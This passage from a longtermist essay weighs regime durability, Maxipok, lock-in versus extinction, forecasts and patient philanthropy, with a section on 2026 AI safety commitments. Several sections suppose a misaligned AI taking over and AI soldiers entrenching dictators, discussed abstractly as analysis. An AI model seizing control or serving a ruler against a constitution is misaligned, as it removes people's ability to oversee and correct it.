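All of these rates depend on what counts as a new regime. For the country-years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. The second definition produces roughly twice as many breakdowns from the same history. For example, only Djuve and colleagues divide the Shah's Iran at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

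The end of a regime can also be an improvement, even when the regime was fairly good. Djuve and colleagues, for example, count extending the vote from men to all adults as a change of regime. And a dictatorship can become far more brutal without a change in who holds power. A breakdown rate measures how long a set of rules lasts, which is only loosely related to how long its good or bad effects last.

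Regime breakdowns tend to cluster in time. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1–5% of regimes fell each year, but in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, about 20% did. Countries invade their neighbours, and revolutions in one country inspire revolutions in others. A single world government would have no neighbours, so the average rate at which national regimes fall is a poor guide to how long it would last.

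Two centuries of data also cannot show whether an arrangement would last ten thousand years or a million, because we would see no breakdowns in either case.

### Harm that outlasts its cause

An institution's effects can last long after the institution has gone. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), the economist Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents listing enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people each present-day African country had lost to the trades. Countries that lost more people relative to their size tended to be poorer in 2000, about a century after the trades had ended.

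Nunn found historical evidence that slave traders took more people from the more densely populated and probably more prosperous areas. This is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that traders went to places that were already poor. He also used each country's distance from the places that imported slaves. Distance affected how many people a country lost, but he argued that it should not otherwise affect how rich the country is now.

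In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly criticised the statistics behind studies of this type. Neighbouring places tend to have similar climates, diseases and trading partners, so fifty countries provide much less information than fifty independent cases would. Kelly took more than two dozen published studies and replaced the historical variable in each with random values that were similar for nearby places. The random values often explained the present at least as well as the real history had.

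Kelly's results mean that many of the published findings are much less certain than they appear, though they don't prove that the past leaves no lasting effects. Nunn's evidence about how the trades worked gives his conclusion some support beyond the correlation. His use of distance helps less, because distance also varies smoothly across the map and could coincide with some other regional pattern.

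Even if Nunn is right, the result covers only a few centuries and shows only that harm can last. To find out whether harm lasts longer than benefit, researchers would have to compare harmful and beneficial events of similar size, including those that left no trace. They rarely do this, because they usually start with an event that someone already suspects had lasting effects.

### The Cathars and the American founders

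MacAskill uses individual cases to show that people try to make their values last. One, from Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, is the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and it has not returned.

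The destruction of the Cathars lasted much longer than the religious unity that the crusade was meant to protect. MacAskill describes how Mary I of England burned Protestants in the sixteenth century and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years, Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. Catholic unity had to be continually enforced, whereas the destruction of the Cathars, like extinction, lasted without further effort.

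The destruction of Catharism may not show that losses last longer than gains, because people can also permanently destroy something harmful. Smallpox, for example, has been eradicated, and keeping it that way requires little beyond guarding the remaining laboratory stocks. The relevant difference is between eliminating something and maintaining it, and either can be good or bad. It is also unclear how much the loss of Catharism mattered in the long run. The crusade's victims suffered terribly, but if the sect would have died out anyway, the crusade may have had little effect on Europe's later religious life.

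MacAskill's example of a good arrangement is the US Constitution. He credits the American founders with making liberal values persist, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. The Constitution itself took effect in 1789. The modifications matter a great deal, because the original document protected slavery. The parts that have lasted include the procedure for amending it.

A single long-lived constitution is weak evidence about *a*. One with a 25% chance of ending each century would have an even chance of lasting as long as the American one has (own calculation). MacAskill also chose the American constitution because it survived, and equally durable autocracies are easy to find. Japan's Tokugawa regime, a hereditary military government, lasted about 253 years, from 1615 (as dated by Djuve and colleagues) to 1868.

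### AI safeguards in 2026

Promises and laws about AI give more recent evidence on whether protective commitments last. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the safety policy under which it had pledged to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge dated from 2023, so it lasted less than three years.

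The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but the EU has postponed its main duties. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, the first of which had been due within a week, to December 2027 and August 2028. But the amendment also strengthened the law by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect in December 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

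On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. As of early October, it was too new to provide evidence about how long such arrangements last.

These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they weren't selected at random. They do suggest that competition can weaken good commitments, since Anthropic's new policy makes pausing depend on how close its rivals are. A lack of rivals would help a tyrant keep power, but it would also give a well-meaning government less reason to abandon its promises.

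### Mortal rulers and outside rivals

All past regimes had mortal rulers, and nearly all had foreign rivals. AGI might remove both limits. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Past breakdown rates come from the period before history settles, so they bound *a* and *b* only for a world without AGI.

The historical evidence gives some idea of which limits have mattered. Geddes and colleagues found that dictatorships survived the fall of the dictator about half the time. In Djuve and colleagues' data, regimes end most often through coups and changes directed by the government itself, and least often through the natural death of a leader. This supports the earlier point that ending ageing would not, by itself, do much to keep dictators in power.

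Machine soldiers that could not rebel would matter most in personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments. A world dictatorship would probably resemble one. In Geddes and colleagues' data, force ended more than 80% of personalist dictatorships. Their leaders rarely negotiate a way out, and one likely reason is that 69% of them faced exile, imprisonment or death after losing power. If loyal machines had prevented every forced ending, fewer than a fifth of these endings would have happened, and some of those may have happened only because the ruler feared a coup.

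Democracies would benefit less from the same protection. Using the Polity measure, Treisman attributes 44% of democratic breakdowns to coups, 8% to invasions, and 49% to elected leaders who dismantled democracy from within. In Freedom House's data, which begin in 1972, such leaders account for 76%. Machines that obeyed whoever held office would stop coups and invasions but make it easier for these leaders to stay in power. Machines that obeyed a constitution might stop all three kinds of breakdown, but no past government has had that option.

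## How much of the present's importance lies in avoiding loss

If good arrangements can last, as bad ones can, people today might shape the far future by improving it as well as by preventing disaster. That casts doubt on step 3 of the argument, the claim that people today mainly decide whether humanity loses. Many longtermists still set their priorities as though step 3 were true, and Nick Bostrom gave them a rule for doing so.

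### Maxipok and the premise behind it

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing. He later turned this into a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for anyone pursuing the impartial good. The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

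William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the Maxipok rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, and Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarizes their case. The rule gives no weight to changes too small to count as existential catastrophes, such as one that made the whole future 5% worse, even though losing 5% of an enormous future's value would be an enormous loss.

Ignoring such changes would be reasonable if almost no possible futures fell between the extremes. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. In their version, the value that human-originating civilisation adds to the universe is very likely to be either close to zero or very high, and nothing people do can give it any other value.

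Dichotomy supports Maxipok if people can also change the probability of ending up in the low cluster, and if differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. An action could then do a great deal of good only by making the high cluster more likely.

The version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi attack is also strict. It holds that in the decisions that matter most, any action that comes close to the greatest possible benefit must also come close to the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. They illustrate "close" with 90% and 88% of the maximum. Someone could reject this version and still find Maxipok a good rule of thumb, since a rule of thumb only has to give better advice than the alternatives most of the time.

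### Three defences of Dichotomy

One defence is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures whatever comes near enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%, while less good civilisations would drift towards zero.

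The best argument for this is about how people spend great wealth. A second house adds less to someone's comfort than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. But helping a millionth person may matter as much to the giver as helping the first. So as people get richer, even those with only a weak wish to do good should eventually devote nearly all their spending to it.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that other wishes are just as hard to satisfy. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Several people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth would satisfy them all. Those who did spend their fortunes on morality could be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to their god. The argument gives a reason to expect that people with insatiable desires will control most resources, but not that their desires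 will be good.

A second defence is that value has an upper limit, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi consider a future in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in peace and freedom on a restored Earth. They doubt that any other future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If they are right, this modest utopia already has a good part of all the value there could be.

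The limit would have to fall in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to get near it but high enough that the world isn't near it already. If the world were already near it, there would be little to gain from surviving. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the value of saving humanity also depends on how many happy aliens there are, which seems absurd.

Suffering creates a worse problem for this defence of Maxipok. Making a utopia ten times bigger may not make it anything like ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad. Value could then have an upper limit but no lower limit, and bad futures would range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad instead of clustering near zero. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one pleasant solar system is already near the upper limit, a chance of more than about one in 10²² that someone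 fills all the others with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation, so the defence could imply that extinction is better.

The third defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than nearly everything else that only futures devoted to it count for much. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per joule. In their precise version of the defence, the best uses must be, on average, more than a thousand times as good as the other positive uses civilisations are likely to choose.

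There is only weak evidence about how much more intense the best experiences are than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought in similar terms. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their physical strength, and pleasure may work the same way.

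Thought experiments about gambles also count against a thousandfold difference. Most people would probably choose ten years as good as the best moments of their life over three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing worth having. However, there was no evolutionary pressure for humans to be capable of the greatest possible joy, so people may be unable to imagine what they are turning down. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because all this evidence is so far removed from the beings it is supposed to describe.

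### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. If those who wanted to produce it held 30% of the resources and everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. Winning them another 1% of the resources would be worth as much as cutting the risk of losing that maximum by one percentage point, but it wouldn't prevent any catastrophe.

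Dichotomy requires that outcomes fall into two clusters and that nobody can move those clusters. Dividing space among a great many groups could meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose that ten thousand groups get equal territories and each has an independent 30% chance of using its territory well. The share used well would almost certainly fall between 28% and 32% (own calculation), so civilisation would either die out or end up near 30%. But better education or institutions before the division could raise each group's chance to 35%, which would move the upper cluster to about 35%.

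MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that people should be very unsure about all of this. Suppose someone gives even odds to a view on which futures fall into two clusters and a view on which they are spread evenly from worst to best. Half of their probability is then spread evenly, so their overall view isn't dichotomous.

This reasoning might fail if far more is at stake on the dichotomous view, because that view would then dominate the average. Someone who was 90% sure that the best use of resources is ten times as good as the others, and 10% sure that it is a thousand times as good, would get most of their expected value from the less likely view. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning gives even more weight to more extreme views. Ratios of a hundred thousand and ten billion also deserve some credence, and if the probabilities fall more slowly than the stakes rise,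 the average grows without limit as more extreme ratios are included. This is a reason to distrust the method, though it doesn't show how to compare the stakes properly.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the things that could become locked in and keep civilisation from the best outcomes might leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The critic accepted that there are exceptions, such as an even division of space between a good civilisation and a worthless one.

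This may well be true, and it would preserve much of Maxipok as practical advice, but it supports step 3 less. If a peaceful, prosperous civilisation counts as a catastrophe because it produces only 5% of what it could have, then avoiding loss includes finding out what is best and persuading people to do it. It would still be true that the present matters because of what could be lost, but only because "lost" would cover every failure to do very well.

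### Splitting the value of an action

*Beyond Existential Risk* includes a formula that separates the two ways an action can help. The baseline, *b*, is what happens if people waste the time or money in question. *P*ᵦ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in that case, and *K*ᵦ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. *P*ₓ and *K*ₓ are the same two quantities if people take action *x* instead. The gain from the action is

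(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ)*K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

Suppose the best achievable future is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If futures without a catastrophe are worth 0.5 on average, the expected value is 0.4. A treaty on AI that raised the chance to 82% and the average to 0.52 would have an existential impact of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 0.82 × 0.02 = 0.0164. Most of the treaty's value would then come from improving the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe, even if its drafters intended it only as a safety measure (own calculation).

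The two terms can also have opposite signs. The strong world government described earlier has a positive existential impact of 1% of the future's value and a negative trajectory impact of 5%.

The formula also shows where there is more to gain. In the example, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while making every surviving future perfect would add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In general, perfect safety is worth more than perfect improvement only if *K*ᵦ is greater than *P*ᵦ (own derivation). So if humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, perfect safety is worth more only if the futures without a catastrophe would average more than 80% of the best achievable.

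MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, takes the opposite view and expects a surviving humanity to get only a small fraction of what it could have had. If he is right, there is more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely, but that doesn't make the future easier to improve. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, while nobody has tested a way to make the next billion years better.

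The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Dropping that assumption adds a third term, the probability of catastrophe multiplied by any improvement in how catastrophes turn out. If people could give a misaligned AI slightly better values, for instance, they would gain something even if it took over. Maxipok leaves out this gain because making a catastrophe milder doesn't raise the probability of avoiding one.

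### Whether improvements wash out

A different defence of Maxipok doesn't need Dichotomy. On this view, futures may differ greatly in value, but people today can't affect which one happens, except by preventing the end of civilisation. The effects of any new law or moral idea would eventually fade.

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill debated this in March 2025 in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mogensen, of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, pointed out that extinction is permanent, and that survival would also be very stable if humanity is passing through a time of perils. He thought the effects of improving values and institutions were far more likely to fade, unless some lock-in event made them last. He asked MacAskill whether the case for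 improving the future depended on a good chance that such an event would happen soon.

MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He expected it to come through institutions that AGI enforces, rulers it keeps alive, or star systems that their owners can easily defend. He thought most of the long-run effect of ordinary politics would be indirect. For example, a change in attitudes to digital minds today might matter in a million years because it influenced the law that later became permanent. Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, but that he hadn't thought about it much and a lot might depend on what lock-in meant.

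The definition of extinction matters as well. Elsewhere in the symposium, MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance that this century brings a point of no return for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Lock-in doesn't have to be very likely to exceed that probability. In the 2026 paper, he and Assadi claim only that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction, a more cautious claim than the one in his reply to Mogensen.

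Extinction would destroy everything, while a lock-in might change only a little, so comparing their probabilities isn't enough to show which matters more. Suppose that surviving futures are worth 0.5 on average. Removing a 3% risk of extinction is then worth 0.015. If lock-in has a 20% chance of happening and people could improve its result by 0.1, doing so is worth 0.02. If the chance is only 5%, doing so is worth 0.005 (own calculations). So Mogensen was right that a great deal depends on how likely lock-in is, but it also depends on how well anyone can predict which choices would improve the result.

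His own view may also include a lock-in. Survival becomes stable after a time of perils only if something keeps the risk low. If institutions or a widespread habit of caution do this, then at least one improvement in how people live lasts. Someone who expects all institutions to decay should expect the protective ones to decay too, and in the models that makes surviving the present much less valuable.

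### What the wash-out view implies about AI takeover

People who believe that improvements wash out often still rank AI takeover among the greatest dangers. MacAskill thinks these views are inconsistent. As discussed earlier, a takeover is bad for the long run only if the AI civilisation it leaves behind is worse than a human one, and on the wash-out view nobody can predict whether it would be.

MacAskill and Assadi therefore say that the wash-out view justifies a narrower rule than Maxipok, which they call Max-PS: maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives in any form. Following it would mean working on whatever could end civilisation altogether, and not on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. In the symposium, Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main danger of this kind, because it could kill all humans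 and leave no AI civilisation behind. He also doubted that another species would evolve a technological culture like ours.

Believers in wash-out can worry about a takeover's effect on the far future only if they think the AI systems might have no conscious experiences. The systems' civilisation might then contain nothing of value, and a takeover would be as bad as extinction. Two participants in the symposium, Greg Colbourn and David Manheim, expected something like this. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that there would be many conscious AI systems after a takeover. Someone who accepted his figure, and thought that all conscious civilisations are equally good in expectation, would consider preventing a takeover at most a fifth as valuable as preventing extinction (own calculation). Believers in wash-out could also oppose a takeover for the nearer-term reason that it might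 kill eight billion people.

### What forum users and forecasters have said

The symposium was part of a week-long debate in which forum users rated a statement on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, according to *Announcing*, the forum's notice of the event. The statement, given in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025), was that it is better for the next available person or funder to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth.

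Under that definition, an AI takeover that kills everyone isn't extinction, and most work on alignment counts as improving the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement partly for that reason. William Kiely thought the footnote changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored it and agreed. Tremlett then considered changing the footnote so that a takeover by AI systems without moral value would count as extinction. Two people with the same view about AI could therefore have voted on opposite sides. The voters were also volunteers from a single website, so the poll doesn't measure expert opinion.

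Several voters who preferred to prevent extinction agreed that improving the future might be more important, but doubted that anyone could do it. Tremlett also distrusted his own ideas of a good future, because the ideals of a century ago would probably look bad to him now. He noted that extinction is worth preventing under most moral views, but he knew of no plan for improving the future with such wide support. Some voters on the other side thought the future might contain more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction could do harm.

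MacAskill thinks the wide support for preventing extinction is a reason for longtermists to work on something else. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million when it assesses safety measures. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He doesn't expect the government to spend that much, but he expects public concern to grow as the dangers become clearer. He thinks hardly anyone will pay to make sure distant galaxies are used well. Tremlett doubts that a figure designed for small trade-offs can show how much people would pay to avoid extinction.

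Forecasters also disagree by large factors. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 80 experts spent four months debating existential risks in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the experts at 3%, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in 2025. That is a reason to give their low extinction estimate less weight, though success at predicting benchmarks doesn't make someone good at predicting extinction.

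Estimates in the symposium ranged even more widely. Fin Moorhouse, who writes with MacAskill, put the chance that all Earth-originating intelligent life dies out this century at much less than 1%. Colbourn put it at about 90% unless governments stop the development of superintelligence. Part of the gap comes from whether an AI civilisation counts as life that matters, so the two might disagree more about how to classify the outcome than about what will happen.

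None of these estimates covers how good the future would be if humanity survived. If someone accepts the tournament experts' 3% and sees no other risk of catastrophe, then by the earlier test they should think there is more to gain from safety only if futures in which humanity survives would average more than 97% of the best achievable value. A risk of permanent dictatorship would lower that threshold.

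### How much of the future gets settled this century

In his essay on persistent path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill measures how much this century decides by how far it will reduce the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread of possible outcomes. He estimates a reduction of about a third, and thinks most of it will come from things other than human extinction or AI taking control.

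The law of total variance shows how such a figure could arise. It divides the total into the variance between the situations people might be in at the end of the century and the average variance that remains within each situation. Suppose that there is a 20% risk of ruin, which is worth 0, and that later value after survival has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Learning whether humanity survived then resolves

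0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04,

and the variance that remains is

0.8 × 0.35² = 0.098.

The total is 0.138, so about 29% of it is resolved during the century. This is close to MacAskill's figure of one third, but here all of that share comes through loss.

The result depends heavily on what survival would be like.

| Risk of ruin | Mean value after survival | Standard deviation after survival | Share of variance that ruin or survival settles |
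|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 94% |

The last row is close to Dichotomy, since nearly all survivors do very well and almost all the uncertainty is about whether there will be survivors. The third row is closer to MacAskill's view that survival would usually bring only a small fraction of the possible value.

His estimate could be correct if the century also settles some of what happens after survival. For example, with the 5% risk in the second row, if survivors are equally likely to end the century on a course worth an average of 0.68 or 0.32, the century resolves about a third of the variance. Of that third, 72% comes from which course the survivors are on (own calculations).

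Even this wouldn't refute step 3. MacAskill's "things other than" extinction and AI takeover include permanent human dictatorship, which is an existential catastrophe if it is bad enough. If the worse of the two courses consists largely of dictatorships, as it might, most of the settled variance would still concern loss. Variance measures distance from the average in both directions, so it can't be used to separate escaping the bad course from reaching the good one.

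Variance also measures uncertainty, not influence. If an exploding star had a 20% chance of killing everyone this century and nobody could prevent it, the century would resolve the same 29% of the variance, but no one's decisions would make a difference. MacAskill's figure is a personal view, not derived from a model, so it is best read as his estimate of how much is still unsettled. On that figure, about two-thirds of the variance would remain unresolved in 2100, which leaves later generations a good deal to decide if they can influence it.

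## Whether to act now or save resources for later

Spending now could help prevent permanent losses, but saving would leave money for later periods that could also decide how the future goes. Two donors who agree that bad AI outcomes are permanent and good ones are not can therefore still disagree about whether to spend a million dollars now or save it. To settle the disagreement, they need numerical estimates of how much good the money would do in each case.

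### The presumption in favour of saving

MacAskill thinks longtermists should start out in favour of saving. If civilisation might last for billions of years, waiting a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future that a donor could affect. Meanwhile, money invested at a real return of 5% a year would grow to about 17,000 times its original value in 200 years.

The world would also be much richer by then, so he gives a second figure. If investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, the fund's share of the economy becomes seven times as large over the same period. The first figure matters for buying something like medicine, but the second matters more in a contest, such as a campaign over who governs or who owns the asteroids, because other people's money has grown too. Many of the later hinges that worry longtermists are contests of this kind, so the gain from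 waiting 200 years for them is closer to sevenfold than 17,000-fold.

People in the future may also spend the money better. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, which is worth 1, and the wrong project is worth nothing. If someone in the future would have an 80% chance, the donor should pass the money on, even if waiting reduces the expected value by up to 0.2.

MacAskill accepts that if the present were exceptionally influential, that would be a good reason to spend now, but he gives two arguments that it probably isn't.

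### How likely it is that now is the most influential time

MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. He says that before considering any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. For example, a random Scot has 100 chances in 5.4 million of being one of Scotland's 100 funniest people. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

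Evidence can overcome a small starting probability, but raising one from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill says that for a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common standard for a significant result, that ratio is about three. The case for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in consists of informal arguments, and he thinks it more likely that they contain a mistake.

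People also tend to exaggerate the importance of whatever is happening around them. More than two thousand years ago, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later.

Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity has a long future. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. But on MacAskill's version, anyone who learned that they lived at the hinge of history would also learn that humanity would last a very long time, so they would have no reason to worry about extinction.

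If the size of the future population, *N*, is uncertain, the starting probability depends on the average of 1/*N*, not on 1 divided by the average *N*. The average of 1/*N* can be far larger, because it is determined mostly by the short futures, while the average *N* is determined mostly by the long ones. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, a random person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people still to come. The overall probability is therefore at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

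That is still small, but it concerns individuals, and a donor choosing when to spend needs to compare periods. If there is a 10% chance that nobody lives after this century, there is at least a 10% chance that no later century will be more influential (own calculation). MacAskill could answer that this danger belongs in the rate at which a donor discounts the future. He puts the risks of extinction and lock-in there in a footnote. Either treatment is reasonable if the donor doesn't count the danger twice.

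Mogensen also points out that only present and future people matter for this decision, since nobody can send money to the past. MacAskill considers a weaker claim, limited to the next thousand years, and thinks it is unlikely for similar reasons. But this century is one of only ten in that period, so with no other information it has about a one in ten chance of being the most influential. Evidence about AI would not have to be extraordinary to raise that chance to a level worth acting on.

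MacAskill thinks some evidence suggests that the present is unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, and the world economy is growing at about 3.5% a year, which can't last. Even if it grew at only 2% a year, after 10,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁹ times the output of today's world economy. He takes this as a reason to expect the most influential people to live within the next few thousand years, but not to expect them to be alive now.

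### What several hinges change

The base-rate argument is about the single most influential time. If history has four hinges, one of them in this century, and nothing else distinguishes them, this century has a one in four chance of containing the most influential one. Having more hinges makes it less surprising that we live at one, but also less likely that ours is the most influential.

Having more hinges doesn't make any one of them a better time to spend resources. In the earlier example, with a 20% risk now and a 5% risk at each of twenty later hinges, removing the present risk is worth 4.75 times as much as removing one of the later risks. The ratio would be the same with only one later hinge, because humanity's chance of surviving the others multiplies both values by the same factor (own derivation).

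More hinges do help savers in other ways. A large fund could spread its spending across them, so its returns would diminish more slowly. Some hinges might also turn out to carry a risk much higher than 5%, and a fund that still had money could respond. But the fund would have to survive every hinge before the one it was saving for.

### Whether growing knowledge favours waiting

MacAskill's second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on doing good directly. That person believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, and would probably have regarded slavery as natural. The case is less clear for someone in 1970, but nobody had yet thought of nuclear winter, and population ethics was not yet a serious field. If growing knowledge has made people more influential, and knowledge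 will keep growing, then future people will probably be more influential than we are.

Mogensen finds this conclusion surprising, since people in the past shaped everything later people can do. The conclusion makes sense only because MacAskill's measure covers direct spending but not investment, and Mogensen thinks the line between them is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment. But he also suggests that people in 1600 may have been influential because they could shape lasting values, including through religious institutions, which treats a very similar activity as direct spending. If investment meant any spending aimed at distant benefits, everything longtermists fund would be investment.

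Mogensen's other, more damaging objection is that MacAskill compares direct spending in the past with direct spending now, whereas a donor has to compare spending now with investing now. Suppose direct spending has become more valuable over the centuries, and investing has always been as valuable as direct spending. The upward trend then gives no reason to prefer investing today.

The inductive argument still gives donors some reason to wait, because people in 2400 may well find our priorities as misguided as we find those of 1600. But this reason applies only to problems that can still be solved later, and better knowledge in 2400 can't help prevent an AI takeover in 2040.

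### Trammell's model of patient giving

Trammell (2020) concludes in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A fully patient philanthropist values a benefit in a hundred years as much as the same benefit today, and discounts the future only because the money might become useless.

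In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell explained why patient donors can gain by waiting. Most people prefer pleasure now to pleasure later and care less about their descendants than about themselves. They will wait only if they are compensated, so interest rates tend to exceed the rate at which helping people becomes more expensive. Someone who doesn't mind waiting gains the difference. In Trammell's example, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of outright ownership. A patient buyer can buy the land, sell such a lease, and own the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the full price.

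In Trammell's basic model, if influentialness stays constant, a lone funder should spend a fixed share of the remaining fund each year. In Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the formula for that share is equivalent to

[*d* + *i*(*c* − 1)]/*c*,

where *i* is the real return on investments, *d* is the yearly discount rate, and *c* measures how quickly the benefits of spending diminish. When *c* is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The table uses a 5% return (own calculations).

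| How quickly benefits diminish (*c*) | Yearly spending if *d* is 0.5% | Yearly spending if *d* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (0.5) | no best rate | 15% |
| Moderately (1) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Quickly (2) | 2.75% | 7.5% |

In the top left cell, spending more slowly is always better, but never spending is worst of all. A real fund would avoid this problem if its returns eventually fell or its managers ran out of things to learn.

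The right column is closer to the beliefs of someone who thinks an AI catastrophe may come soon. According to *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, savings can become worthless not only through an existential catastrophe, but also because a government or an invader might take the money, or its managers' values might change. The paper proposes starting from ordinary investors' discount rate, inferred from investment returns, and adjusting it for how philanthropists differ. The adjustment is difficult because investors, unlike philanthropists, don't mind much if their heirs spend the money on something else. A strict charter could stop a fund from changing its purpose, but it would also preserve the founder's mistakes. For example, Wiblin and colleagues mention that the Rhodes Scholarships' initial charter limited them to white Christian men.

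Trammell's 2024 paper adds a second funder who is less patient and pays for the same public good. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until their money runs out, and then the patient funder starts spending. Even a slight difference in patience produces this split. The impatient funder also gains by going first, because they can spend faster knowing that someone else will pay for the later years.

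Suppose impatient donors hold 90% of the money and discount at 5% a year, while a patient donor holds the rest and discounts at 1%. If *c* is 1, the patient donor should wait about 61 years before spending anything (own calculation from Trammell's formulas). Differences this large are realistic. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism community in which 44% of the 377 people who answered the question reported no pure preference for sooner benefits, while 10% reported a preference of at least 5% a year.

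Trammell thinks that laws requiring charitable funds to spend a minimum each year can greatly set back the goals of patient donors. If such a donor controls only a tiny share of the money for a cause, being forced to spend early is almost as bad, by the donor's own standards, as losing the whole fund. The cause already has plenty of money in the early years, so the donor's contribution adds little then.

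### One fund and two hinges

The ratio of 4.75, for a 20% risk now and a 5% risk later, also gives a test of whether to save. Assume that each unit of money removes the same share of the risk at either hinge. Saving then does more good if

growth of the money × chance of keeping the money and its purpose > 4.75.

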